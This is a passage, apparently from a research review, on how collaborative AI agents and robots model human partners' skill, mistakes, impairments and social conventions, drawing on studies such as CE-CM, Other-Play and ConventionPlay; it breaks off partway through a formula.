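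Fitting β makes up for some systematic errors. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it improved guesses about the goals of short-sighted people, who care too little about later rewards. It did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of a good outcome. The β that best fitted an optimist changed from one goal to another, so a value measured on one task did not carry over to another.

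Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, applied the exponential rule to whole policies instead of separate choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total score of policy π. The person picks a policy once and keeps it, so each action is evidence about later ones. Suppose, in a simplified example, that the agent assigns a probability of 0.88 to a habit of going the short way and 0.12 to a habit of going the long way, and assumes that people depart from their habit one time in ten. After the person goes the long way once, the probability of the long-way habit rises to 0.55, then to 0.92 after a second time and 0.99 after a third.

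There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes in the situation and a string of random numbers. Each string produces a different policy. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. In a small test world where a person walks back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples, one number controlled which side the person took on the way out and another controlled the side on the way back. A second network was then trained on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones. The method doesn't require recordings of people, provided the designer knows what the task rewards.

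The researchers tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked together in three kitchens. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes and did almost as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained assistants with each kind of model, then paired them with a simulated human. Assistants trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. But an assistant that could remember its partner's earlier actions did about as well as one that could not, so the gain seems to have come from training with more realistic partners, not from adapting to each one. The method also still gives more weight to policies that score well, and may fail with someone who is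 very bad at the task.

### Where mistakes come from

An agent that knows a person will repeat a mistake can keep out of their way. To help them, or to predict what they will do in a new situation, it also needs to know why they make the mistake. For example, if a person walks away from a pot that is about to boil over, the agent needs to know why they left.

| Possible cause | What else the robot might see | Useful help |
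|---|---|---|
| A random slip | They usually watch the pot | Turn down the heat this time |
| Planning only a step or two ahead | They manage immediate steps well but miss later consequences | Point out what will happen next |
| Forgetting | They go back to check things they have already checked | Remind them at the right moment |
| A false belief | They act sensibly for someone who thinks the hob is off | Tell them that it is on |

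They may also be unable to move the pot, which is not a mistake at all and is a matter for the next section.

The Boltzmann model ignores how much planning it takes to find a good action. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. They go to the orange star when it is easy to find, but settle for the blue one when finding the orange one takes more search, even though the walk to it is just as short. The paper models such a person as running a search that stops when a budget runs out, and the agent infers this budget along with the person's goals. This takes little compute, since a search of 20 steps also produces the results of all the shorter searches.

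The budget model predicted 44% of simulated maze walkers' moves and a Boltzmann model predicted 20%, but the walkers had been built to search exactly as the budget model assumes. With real chess players, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.8% predicted by a rival model that varied how much players rely on search instead of habit. The inferred budgets were plausible, rising with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. A budget therefore reflects the situation as well as the person, so a good cook in a hurry may plan like a novice.

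In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their model learns one set of payoffs and several policies that look different distances ahead, then mixes the policies according to the situation. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched what the person did, in episodes not used for training.

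| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Plans over the whole future | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mix of planning depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of planning depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no model of planning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Near a vehicle, the model shifted towards shorter planning for pedestrians and longer planning for drivers, so an agent can't assume that danger makes people plan less far ahead. The estimated shift for drivers varied a good deal between training runs, so it would be an unreliable basis for judging any one driver.

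A forgetful person may behave sensibly given what they remember. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulated people who had to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching end of a corridor. At every step, they had some probability of forgetting each sighting of the object. They learned to plan around their forgetfulness. With a perfect memory, they looked once and left. When the probability was 0.4, they lingered to look again, and at 0.7 they sometimes went back to check. When it was 1, they guessed without looking.

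To infer how forgetful someone is, the program keeps many guesses about their memory and, for each guess, many simulations of what they now remember. It gives more weight to the guesses that make the person's latest action likely. After 45 steps, its average error had fallen by 90%.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could stay silent, give a reminder for a small penalty or suggest an action for a larger one. It mostly left people with good memories alone, gave many more reminders to moderately forgetful people, and gave direct suggestions to people who would immediately forget a reminder. All of these people were simulated, and their forgetting matched the program's model exactly, whereas real forgetting is less regular.

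**False beliefs.** Someone can also plan well but be mistaken about the situation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who notice only some of the objects on the road. Noticing an object takes effort, so drivers tend to do it only if it would improve their plan, but habit can bias them. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice that a driver from North Dakota would spot. In the simulation, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drove over one icy patch and avoided another. A driver with a strong bias drove over both and risked sliding into parked cars. A robot that assumed this driver had seen the ice might wrongly conclude that they didn't mind the risk of crashing.

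Banerjee and colleagues tried to infer the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 drives each. They could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that most drivers notice the cars whatever their bias, so the bias seldom shows in their driving. The most dangerous blind spots can therefore be the hardest to detect from ordinary behaviour.

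### Human data or cognitive theory?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should learn its partner models from recordings of people or derive them from a theory of how people think. Chess provided early evidence for learning from recordings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 versions of the chess program Stockfish that could search only to a limited depth. Some of these versions were roughly as strong as weaker players, but they did not reproduce those players' moves. Maia, a family of programs trained on tens of millions of human games, imitates players at chosen levels much more closely, so weaker players evidently differ from stronger ones in more than how far ahead they search.

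Kim and colleagues' results also favour learning from data, since plain imitation best predicted people's next action. However, when the models completed whole episodes by themselves, the planning model came slightly closer than imitation to each person's success rate. The test also suited imitation because the tasks and participants were the same as in training, although the road layouts and traffic were new. Banerjee and colleagues argue that imitation works when data are plentiful and new situations resemble old ones, but that if either condition fails, an agent needs stronger assumptions about how people plan.

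Imitation and search can also work together. In the chess study by Jacob and colleagues, an imitation model alone predicted 42.1% of moves, and adding search raised this by about two percentage points.

The better approach may depend on the partner. An agent that serves the public will have many recordings of typical adults but few of people who are unusually forgetful or misunderstand the task. Imitation will probably work well for typical adults. For the others, a theory at least lets the designer simulate partners nobody has recorded. But so far the evidence for the memory and attention models comes from simulated people who obey the theory, so it doesn't show that the models would fit the unusual people for whom they are most needed.

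Theory can also help an agent separate what people want from what they do by mistake, which imitation alone cannot do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming a person is noisily rational can lead to worse guesses about their goals than ignoring their behaviour altogether. Getting just the type of irrationality right improved the guesses significantly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that, under certain assumptions, each improvement in the model of the person makes the inferred goals more accurate.

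### What happens when an agent misjudges skill

An agent that overestimates someone's skill misreads their mistakes as preferences. Suppose a robot thinks a person is equally likely to want soup with or without salt. The version they want is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8. They add salt by mistake. If the robot assumes low skill (β = 0.1), it gives a probability of 0.55 to their wanting salt, so it should ask. If it assumes high skill (β = 3), the probability is 0.998, and it will add salt to the next bowl.

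Ghosal and colleagues proved that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true goal remains among the best explanations at any β, though a low β leaves the agent less certain of it. So Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't measure β to choose a low value.

Overestimating a partner's skill also spoils joint plans. *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Hong and colleagues, 2023) pairs an expert program that looks 20 moves ahead with a novice that looks 2 ahead. The two take turns moving one figure. Coins worth 100 points each lie beyond a wall of fire, and each turn that ends in the fire loses 2 points. Two experts walk through and score 1,490. The novice can't see as far as the coins, so it steps back out whenever the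 expert steps into the fire. If the expert overestimates the novice, they repeat this for the whole game and score −20. If the expert infers how far ahead the novice looks, it enters the fire once and gives up, and they score −2.

The adaptive expert avoids a pointless struggle but still gets none of the coins. If its partner were a human novice, the expert would do much better to explain that the coins are there. Jin and colleagues designed this game to show the problem clearly. In 960 games of a cooperative form of checkers, teams with an adaptive expert won more games than they lost against teams without one, but only by 3.3% of the games played.

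Ignoring a partner's weakness can also hurt a team's results. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied a form of chess in which a coin toss before each move decides whether a strong program or its weak partner, a version of Maia, plays. One of the strong programs simulated what the other players were likely to do over the next two turns. Its team took 66.5% of the points against a team led by Leela, a much stronger program that ignores its partner's weakness. In ordinary chess against Leela, the same program took 14%.

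The researchers then paired the strong programs with partners of a different skill level from the one they were designed for. Programs designed for the stronger version of Maia still beat Leela's team when paired with the weaker version, but programs designed for the weaker version did not always succeed with the stronger one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that these programs played poor moves as traps for weak players, which backfired when stronger players didn't fall for them. A kitchen robot could make a similar error if it mistook an expert for a novice and moved a knife out of the way just as the expert reached for it.

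These results can be reconciled with the advice to guess low, because assuming a low β is different from assuming a weak chess partner. A low β spreads the agent's predictions over many actions and makes it cautious, whereas the chess programs relied on their partners making particular mistakes. An agent that is unsure of someone's skill should therefore allow for a wider range of behaviour without relying on the person to fail in a particular way.

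An agent that estimates a person's skill correctly can still fail if it expects the wrong kind of mistake. Hamade and colleagues weakened the chess engine Stockfish until it played at the same level as Maia, a weaker program trained to imitate human players. Programs trained with one of these partners lost when paired with the other. Differences between individual people mattered less. With models of 23 real players as partners, a program that used only each player's approximate rating took a median of 53.3% of the points against the chess engine Leela's team, and clearly beat that team with 18 of the 23.

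## How can an agent recognise and allow for a partner's impairment?

Suppose a robot and a person are clearing out a storeroom, and the person never lifts the heavy box. They may be unable to lift it, they may be strong enough but hate lifting, or they may be following a sensible plan to carry the lamps instead.

The right help depends on why the person left a heavy box for the robot. If they can't lift it, the robot must take every heavy box itself. If they dislike lifting, the robot can usually do it for them but can still ask for help when it is busy. If they left the box because they were following a plan, they need no special help, and may well pick up the next one when the robot is at the other end of the room.

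Tisnikar and colleagues separate capability from preference for this reason. Capability also carries over better to new tasks. Someone who can't lift a box in the storeroom can't lift it in the garage either, but an agent can't learn much about how they like to cook from their preference for carrying lamps.

People have to make the same judgement about one another. Xiang, Vélez and Gershman (2023), in *Collaborative Decision Making Is Grounded in Representations of Other People's Competence and Effort*, propose that collaboration depends on understanding what others can do as well as what they think. Effort matters because a person's failure to lift a box reveals very little about their limits unless they tried hard to lift it.

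### Capability Estimation via Contextual Models

Capability Estimation via Contextual Models (CE-CM), a method from Tisnikar and colleagues, represents a partner as a binary capability vector, a list of abilities marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. In TidyUP, a simulated household, the list has 20 entries, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. If the partner tries an action that needs a missing ability, the action has no effect.

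Twenty abilities allow about a million different vectors. To apply Bayes' rule exactly, the robot would have to work out how likely the observed behaviour was under each of them, which takes too much planning. CE-CM uses simulation to approximate the answer:

1. The robot records how the pair completed a task whose goal it knows.
2. It draws 500 capability vectors at random. In TidyUP, each ability has an 80% chance of being present in a draw.
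3. For each vector, it computes a joint plan, meaning the best way for the pair to do the task if the partner had exactly those abilities.
4. It keeps the vector if the plan passes through nearly the same situations as the recording.
5. For each ability, it works out what share of the kept vectors include it, counting those kept from earlier tasks. In TidyUP, it assumes the partner has the ability if the share is above half.
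6. It plans the next task on that assumption and carries out only its own part of the plan.

For example, if the robot has kept 40 vectors and only 10 of them include lifting, the share is 0.25 and the robot takes the heavy boxes itself.

The cut-off at one half would be dangerous with hot soup. It would treat a person with a 19% chance of a weak grip as fully able, although that chance was enough reason to set the pan down in the earlier example. A designer could avoid this error by calculating expected payoffs directly from the shares.

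Tisnikar and colleagues tested CE-CM in TidyUP with two simulated partners. One could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, and the other could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. Within five tasks, CE-CM's estimates of both partners' abilities were almost all correct. A rival method that counted only the abilities a partner had already shown took longer. The partner could also overrule the robot, and these corrections fell from about 75% of actions to under 30% with the more able partner and under 5% with the less able one.

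TidyUP makes the storeroom problem easier than it is in real life, because the robot is given the partner's preferences in advance. For instance, handling a plate carries a penalty of 1 for the partner and 4 for the robot. If the partner still leaves the plates to the robot, the robot can rule out dislike as the reason.

The researchers then used a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, in which players choose commands such as "chop" and "deliver". After five tasks with simulated partners, CE-CM was still wrong about roughly two of the ten abilities. It gave its partners far fewer jobs they couldn't do, but two of the three kinds of partner still corrected it about as often as before. Several ways of making a dish were equally good, so knowing what a partner could do didn't reveal which way they would choose.

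### Why one optimal plan was not enough

Fifteen people with an average age of 28 then played 15 rounds each, producing 225 recordings, or trajectories. The game imposed the limits by listing commands that the player couldn't use, so nobody had to cope with pain or work around a weak hand. The assistant followed a fixed policy and announced its next action, which the player could overrule. The researchers ran their methods on the recordings afterwards, so no agent adapted to anyone during play.

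CE-CM typically kept fewer than ten vectors per task, because people seldom did what the planner would have done. Suppose a player who can't chop fetches a plate and then a tomato, but the planner's best plan for such a player starts with the tomato. The sequences don't match, so CE-CM rejects the correct vector. If it rejects all the others too, it learns nothing from that round.

An extended version, CE-CM-Div, computes up to 50 clearly different plans for each vector and keeps the vector if any plan comes close to the recording. After five tasks, it had kept 120 to 175 vectors. The table shows the share of abilities that each method got wrong.

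| What the player could not do | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div |
|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 |

CE-CM-Div is much better than CE-CM, but its estimates are still too poor to rely on. Players who couldn't handle vegetables lacked three of the ten abilities, as did those who couldn't handle plates or deliver. A robot that assumed they could do everything would have scored 0.30, almost the same as CE-CM-Div. The measure also treats missing a real limit and assuming a false one as equal errors, though in a kitchen the first could lead to a scald and the second would lead the robot to take over a job the person could do.

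### When a helper hides the limit

Many people with an impairment already have a helper, and a good helper can make the impairment harder to see. If a carer always takes the heavy end of a table, the other person appears to carry it without difficulty.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, studied this problem with simulated robots that carry a rod or beam together. One robot has a hidden limit, such as a joint that turns only slowly, and its partner compensates. A third robot watches them. For each possible limit, it predicts how both robots would act and compares the prediction with what they did. It then takes the partner's place on a new task with obstacles.

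In a test with two fixed robot arms, the method's error after one demonstration was 0.031 when it used both robots' behaviour and 0.068 when it used only the limited robot's. The new helper then completed 85% of the new tasks, compared with 89% when it was given the true limits and none when it planned without any information about them. It completed 44% with estimates from CE-CM-Div, although that method was designed for abilities such as handling plates, not for the limits of individual joints.

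These results suggest that a robot in a care home should watch the carer as well as the person being helped. However, Ye and colleagues gave their method the goal, the physics, a model of how the robots choose their actions and a list of possible limits. A robot watching two people move a table would know much less.

### Estimating how far a person can reach

Many impairments reduce an ability without removing it. *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (Semeraro, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes each joint by an impairment coefficient from 0, for a normal range of movement, to 1, for almost none. The robot estimates the coefficients for bending the shoulder and elbow, and is meant to help people return to work after an arm injury.

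The robot holds out a mug at a random point, the person reaches for it, and a camera system measures the angles of their arm. The robot then updates its estimate with a particle filter, which keeps many weighted guesses, called particles. Each of the 50 particles is a pair of coefficients. For each pair, a model of the human arm predicts the posture a person with those coefficients would use to reach the mug. The robot gives more weight to the pairs whose predictions match the measured posture. When only a few pairs still have much weight, it replaces the whole set with slightly altered copies of the more likely pairs.

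The robot stops when its estimate has been precise three times in a row or after 25 handovers, whichever comes first. In simulations of 1,600 combinations of shoulder and elbow limits, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.09, but the estimate became precise enough for the robot to stop early in only 434 of them. The simulated people also moved exactly as the robot's arm model predicted, which real people won't.

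Only one person, a 32-year-old man, tested the real robot. He acted out partial and complete limits in his shoulder or elbow, wearing a harness to restrict his movement. When his elbow couldn't bend, the robot settled on an estimate after 11 handovers. It needed 22 handovers for a complete shoulder limit, because the early mug positions mainly required him to bend his elbow.

The estimate was least accurate when his elbow was free. The robot's coefficient for the elbow was off by 0.4 because he could reach the mug mostly by moving his shoulder. As with the box in the storeroom, the robot mistook a movement he didn't need for one he couldn't make. It could avoid this by choosing handover positions that force the elbow to bend, just as the soup robot offers a spoon to learn about someone's grip. Choosing positions this way would also reduce the number of handovers, which matters for someone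 whose arm hurts. Semeraro and colleagues leave such a method for future work.

Once a robot knows a person's movement limits, it can change where and how it offers an object. Lagomarsino and Tassi (2026), in *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments*, tested this with ten healthy people by attaching rigid links to their arms to lock the elbow or wrist. When the robot offered an object at a point comfortable for people with full movement, participants with a locked elbow twisted their trunk and raised their shoulder to reach it. When the robot allowed for the locked elbow, they compensated less with the trunk and the rest of the arm. Over the whole experiment, participants also reported less physical demand and effort with the adapted handovers. However, they had only just lost the use of a joint, and someone who has lived with a stiff elbow for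 years may already have a way of reaching that the robot should not try to change.

### How much help to give

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine control the same movement together. Someone with a tremor might steer a robot arm with a joystick while software steadies it. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common formula for blending the two:

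final command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command

α is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the machine has full control). Suppose the tremor pushes the arm to the left at 10 cm per second, but the machine calculates that it should move left at 2 cm per second. With α at 0.75, the arm moves left at 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 cm per second.

Blending two good commands can also produce a bad one. If the person steers left around a jug and the machine steers right, an equal blend sends the arm straight into the jug. Some systems avoid this by dividing the work. For example, the person positions the hand and the machine controls its grip. Others pass control back and forth at set points in the task.

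The designer can fix α in advance or let the user set it. The system can also adjust it during the task, depending on how close the arm is to an obstacle, how tired the person seems or how confident the system is about what they want. Farhadi and colleagues note that greater confidence usually leads to more help. But confidence about a person's aim is a poor measure of how much help they need. If α depended only on confidence, a skilled user with an obvious aim would get the most help, and someone whose tremor made their aim hard to read would get the least.

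An agent may also have to decide which tasks to help with. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that compares the tasks a user does alone with those they ask a robot to do. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, rates each task's demands, including grip strength, bending down, memory and attention. The system then learns which demands tend to go with requests for help.

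In one staged scenario, the user did jobs that involved no bending and asked the robot to do the jobs that required it. When the user later said "help me with the laundry", the robot's most frequent suggestion was to pick up a sock from the floor. Across three such scenarios, at least one of the robot's top two suggestions fitted both the user's pattern and the task in 29 of 30 trials, though it took about a minute to produce them. The user then chooses from the suggestions.

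This approach can be useful even when it is unclear whether the person can't bend or would rather not, because picking up the sock helps either way. The difference matters when the robot can't do the job itself and has to decide whether to leave it to the person. Aliasghari and Nejat have not yet tested the system with disabled users.

### Evidence from disabled people

Testing a method on healthy people whose impairment is simulated, by locking a joint or forbidding some commands, can show that it works in principle, but not whether disabled people would want it. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) includes a few disabled users in its analysis of what people said about two feeding robots.

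One feeding robot decides when to offer the next bite. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that detects chewing and speech, and the robot waits while they are busy. Fifteen people without motor impairments and two with them compared it with a robot that waited for them to open their mouth and one that fed them at fixed intervals. A second feeding system uses facial expressions to adjust how fast the spoon approaches and how close it comes. None of the 26 people who tried it had motor impairments.

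One of the two disabled participants said of the glasses, "I'm in control of the meal", and liked being able to talk while eating. Many of the others also felt in control without giving commands, but a few preferred to open their mouth because it was a clear signal. One had to stay alert because the robot sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing. Among those who tried the other robot, some wanted it to move faster or come closer, while others wanted it to move slower or stop further away.

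Two people are far too few to show what disabled users in general prefer. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research on robot feeding in which people with mobility impairments did not all want the robot to be more autonomous, and suggest that people who would otherwise need a carer may put up with more mistakes than people who can feed themselves. If so, tests with healthy volunteers may misrepresent how reliable such a robot needs to be.

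### Dementia, tiredness and drink

There is even less evidence about cognitive and temporary impairments. Zhu and colleagues' assistant, which learned when to remind forgetful people, was tested only with simulated people. In one test of PARAssist, the robot learned to help a receptionist with tasks that depended on remembering class schedules, but one of the researchers played the receptionist. Neither project included people with dementia, and none of the experiments above examined how a robot should treat someone who is exhausted or drunk.

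The methods for estimating physical limits would need changes to handle such cases. CE-CM relies on partners knowing their own abilities and correcting the robot when it is wrong. A drunk person may insist that they can carry the soup. A person with dementia may be able to do every step of a recipe but lose track of which step comes next, and a list of separate abilities would not show this.

These impairments can also come and go within hours. CE-CM gives the same weight to old evidence as to new, so many sober evenings could outweigh one drunken one. When a simulated partner switched from one set of limits to another after five tasks, CE-CM did adapt, eventually getting only about one ability in ten wrong. But it needed further tasks to do so, and by then the person might be asleep. PARAssist learns from the past seven days, which is also too slow to catch the effects of one bad night.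 For someone whose condition varies, a robot would do better to offer the spoon again at each visit than to rely on last week's estimate. (Impaired road users and vulnerable users of chatbots raise further problems, which later sections discuss.)

### Should an agent infer an impairment at all?

A robot that never allows for impairment will suit people with full movement but exclude many others. Lagomarsino and Tassi cite United Nations figures showing that 27% of disabled people of working age have jobs, compared with 56% of other people. They add that most robots that work alongside people are designed for able-bodied users. However, a robot that does allow for impairment can also cause harm.

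**Loss of practice.** If a robot always does what a person finds difficult with an injured arm, the person may stop using the arm and lose more of its function. Lagomarsino and Tassi call this "learned non-use". Their robot comes only part of the way, so the person still uses the movement they have. Practice also matters for skills. *Optimizing competence in the service of collaboration* points out that people get better at jobs they do often, so the person who is best at a job today may not be the best one to give it to. Designers of rehabilitation robots already adjust how much the robot helps to suit the patient's performance. A household robot could do the same, provided the person wants to practise. Someone with a permanent impairment may prefer to save their strength for something else.

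A wrong label can also prevent the robot from discovering its mistake. Once a robot labels someone as unable to lift, it takes all the heavy boxes and never sees the person lift one. If the person then gets weaker from lack of practice, the label may become true. The robot can reduce this risk by treating its estimate as provisional and occasionally offering the person a job that is safe to fail at, such as carrying a light box.

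To learn about an impairment, a robot may have to watch someone closely. PARAssist records what people do and where, and transcribes their conversations. An employer who saw a list of a person's weaknesses might use it against them. CE-CM's list of abilities is easy to read, which would let the person check and correct it but would also make a leak more revealing. A robot could store the instruction "put full pans on the counter" instead of the more sensitive label "weak grip", though someone could still guess the reason for the instruction.

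Asking avoids much of this watching, but people who are uncomfortable with the question may not answer truthfully. Suppose the soup robot asks whether the person can take a full pan, and asking lowers its payoff by 1, as the spoon test does. If everyone answers truthfully, the robot's expected payoff is 8.7 − 1 = 7.7, compared with 6.81 for offering the spoon. If half the people with a weak grip are embarrassed and say they can manage, the expected payoff from asking drops to 6.6, and offering the spoon becomes the better choice.

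Stigma therefore makes the robot less safe as well as hurting people's feelings. The robot can avoid some of the embarrassment by asking about the help it could give instead of about the person. Anyone can say yes to "Shall I put it down here?" without explaining whether they have a weak grip or are holding a knife.

People also need to be able to change or refuse help after it starts. Farhadi and colleagues argue that the person should lead, setting the goals and stepping in when the machine gets something wrong. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a robot that responds to natural cues could have an explicit safety override. For someone with a motor impairment, the override must not depend on movements they have lost, so a feeding robot for a person who can't use their hands needs a stop control that doesn't require hands.

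Asking a person whether they want help, and letting them override the robot, work less well when the impairment affects judgement. A person with dementia may not remember agreeing to be helped, and a drunk person may refuse help they need. The robot can still choose actions that are safe whatever the person answers, such as leaving hot soup on the counter until it cools.

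## How can an agent work with people who follow different norms?

A skilled and healthy cook can still confuse a robot if they learned to do things another way. Some kitchens keep clean knives in a drawer, and others hang them on the wall. This is a convention, because either place works, and a robot that picks the wrong one only makes people search for a knife. Many kitchens also have a norm against tasting the soup and putting the spoon back in the pot. Doing so suits the person tasting, but the others object.

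*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines norms by shared patterns of sanctioning, the ways a group encourages some behaviour and discourages other behaviour. On this definition, a norm need not be common practice. For example, handwashing can be a norm among cooks who often forget to do it, if they scold each other for forgetting.

An agent benefits from following a convention that everyone else follows, so it only has to find out what the convention is. With a norm, the agent must also decide whether to comply.

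### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

One approach is to find a way of working that doesn't depend on any arbitrary choice. Other-Play, the method with which Hu and colleagues trained their Hanabi agent on shuffled colours, does this in three steps:

1. The designer lists the task's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In an empty passage, left and right can swap places. In Hanabi, any colour can swap with any other.
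2. Before each practice game, the program gives each of the two copies its own random relabelling.
3. The copies learn the joint plan with the highest average score over all the relabellings.

In symbols, Other-Play looks for the pair of policies (π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>) that maximises the average of J(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>)), where J is the score and φ is a random relabelling.

In the passage from the first section, two copies that keep right score 1 in ordinary self-play. Under Other-Play, one copy's right is the other's left half the time, so they average 0.5. If one stops and the other walks on, they score 0.6 however the sides are labelled, so Other-Play selects that plan. But Other-Play does not use what the robot could know about local custom. Where nine people in ten keep right, a robot that kept right would average 0.9.

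Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents to play Hanabi by ordinary self-play, using four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other. One used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, which shuffles the colours during training, raised the average between different agents to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which of their cards were playable. Some private signals remained. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling can't remove a signal that is the same for every colour.

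Treutlein and colleagues show that Other-Play also fails when incompatible plans tie for the best score. In the passage, either the robot or the person can stop while the other walks. Both plans score 0.6, but if each side prepares for a different one, they may both stand and wait. A tie-breaking rule solves the mathematical problem, but both sides must have agreed on it beforehand.

### Finding out which conventions a partner supports

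Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) object in *ConventionPlay* that people don't always settle on the obvious convention, even where there is one, because their habits come from their own past and their earlier partners. If two sisters have always pulled the third lever, they will go on pulling it, and an agent that pulls the one lever worth 0.9 points will score nothing with either of them.

Results from Hanabi give this objection some support. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that hand-written agents that follow human conventions have averaged up to 15 points with people, close to the Other-Play agent's 15.75. People also consider these agents better teammates than agents that learned by self-play. The scores come from different groups of players, so the comparison is rough.

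ConventionPlay, the method of Sriraman and colleagues, prepares an agent for partners who already have conventions, some of whom can switch between several:

1. Train a population of agents by self-play, so that each sticks to one convention.
2. Pair them all with each other, and group together those that score well with the same partners. Each group counts as one convention.
3. Train a second population of adaptive partners. Each learns to work with a random selection of the conventions, always more than one but never all.
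4. Train the final agent with both populations, without telling it which kind of partner it has.

The final agent does best by trying a better convention than the one its partner is using, and dropping it if the partner doesn't follow.

Suppose a robot and a cook plate 20 meals together. The cook starts with a division of work that is worth 6 points a meal. A better division is worth 10, but a meal is worth nothing if the two clash. The robot tries the better division for the first three meals, and they clash each time. If the cook then switches, the pair scores 17 × 10 = 170 points. If the cook can't switch, the robot goes back to the original division and they score 17 × 6 = 102, compared with the 120 they would have scored by using it throughout. Trying the better division therefore scores more on average if the chance that the cook can switch is above about 26%.

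Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three games: matching a partner's action over 20 rounds, meeting at one of six landmarks, and Task-Relay, in which two players build an object with different tools. The table gives normalised scores for the versions where every convention has a different value. The best rival method differs between cells.

| Game | Rigid partners: ConventionPlay / best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay / best rival |
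|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 / 37.4 | 52.6 / 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 / 56.5 | 66.1 / 53.7 |
| Task-Relay | 44.7 / 44.3 | 53.7 / 14.5 |

Rival agents did badly in Task-Relay because they and their adaptive partners kept waiting for each other to commit. Sriraman and colleagues put ConventionPlay's overall gain at 10–50% with adaptive partners and its loss at 0–5% with rigid ones. The loss was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differ in value. With rigid partners in that version, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 and the best rival scored 81.3.

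All of these partners were programs, so the experiments don't show how people respond to being steered. A cook may be able to switch conventions but not want to, and a novice may lose track. The method also gives every convention equal weight, although one custom often dominates a region, and it covers only the conventions its own training produced. In these games, a failed probe loses a few points, but in a kitchen it could burn someone, so a robot should not probe while it and the cook are both holding hot pans.

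### Who goes first at a crossing?

Some customs are hard to write down as a list of alternatives. When a pedestrian and a driver reach a crossing together, they settle who goes first within seconds, mostly by changing speed. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what makes this coordination work.

They recruited 96 adults aged 18 to 55, who played 3,456 games in pairs. On a screen, one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, moving along straight paths that crossed. Players could change only their speed, and a game lasted about six seconds. They also played some games against a program, without knowing which partners were human. The scoring worked as follows:

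- Both players start with 50 points and lose about 17 for each second they spend speeding up or slowing down, until the 50 points are gone.
- The first to cross earns another 50.
- If they collide, both lose all their points, and the pedestrian scores −150 and the vehicle −100.

A pair can earn up to 150 points in a game or lose 250. Yang and colleagues compared high-scoring games with low-scoring ones and found three principles.

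The first is outcome predictability, which means that both players can soon tell who will cross first. A neural network trained on the games looks at the last second of movement and gives a probability p to each of three outcomes: the pedestrian crosses first, the vehicle crosses first, or they collide. The researchers then compute the entropy of these probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty:

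h = −Σ p × log<sub>2</sub> p

The entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1.58 when all three are equally likely. In smooth games, its total over time usually stayed below 5.27. The agent treats a higher total as a deadlock that it should break by clearly speeding up or slowing down.

Value alignment means that one player claims priority while the other yields. Yang and colleagues measure it with social value orientation, a psychological scale for how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff relative to their own. The scale is an angle, which here runs from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism:

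θ = arctan(r<sub>other</sub> ÷ r<sub>self</sub>)

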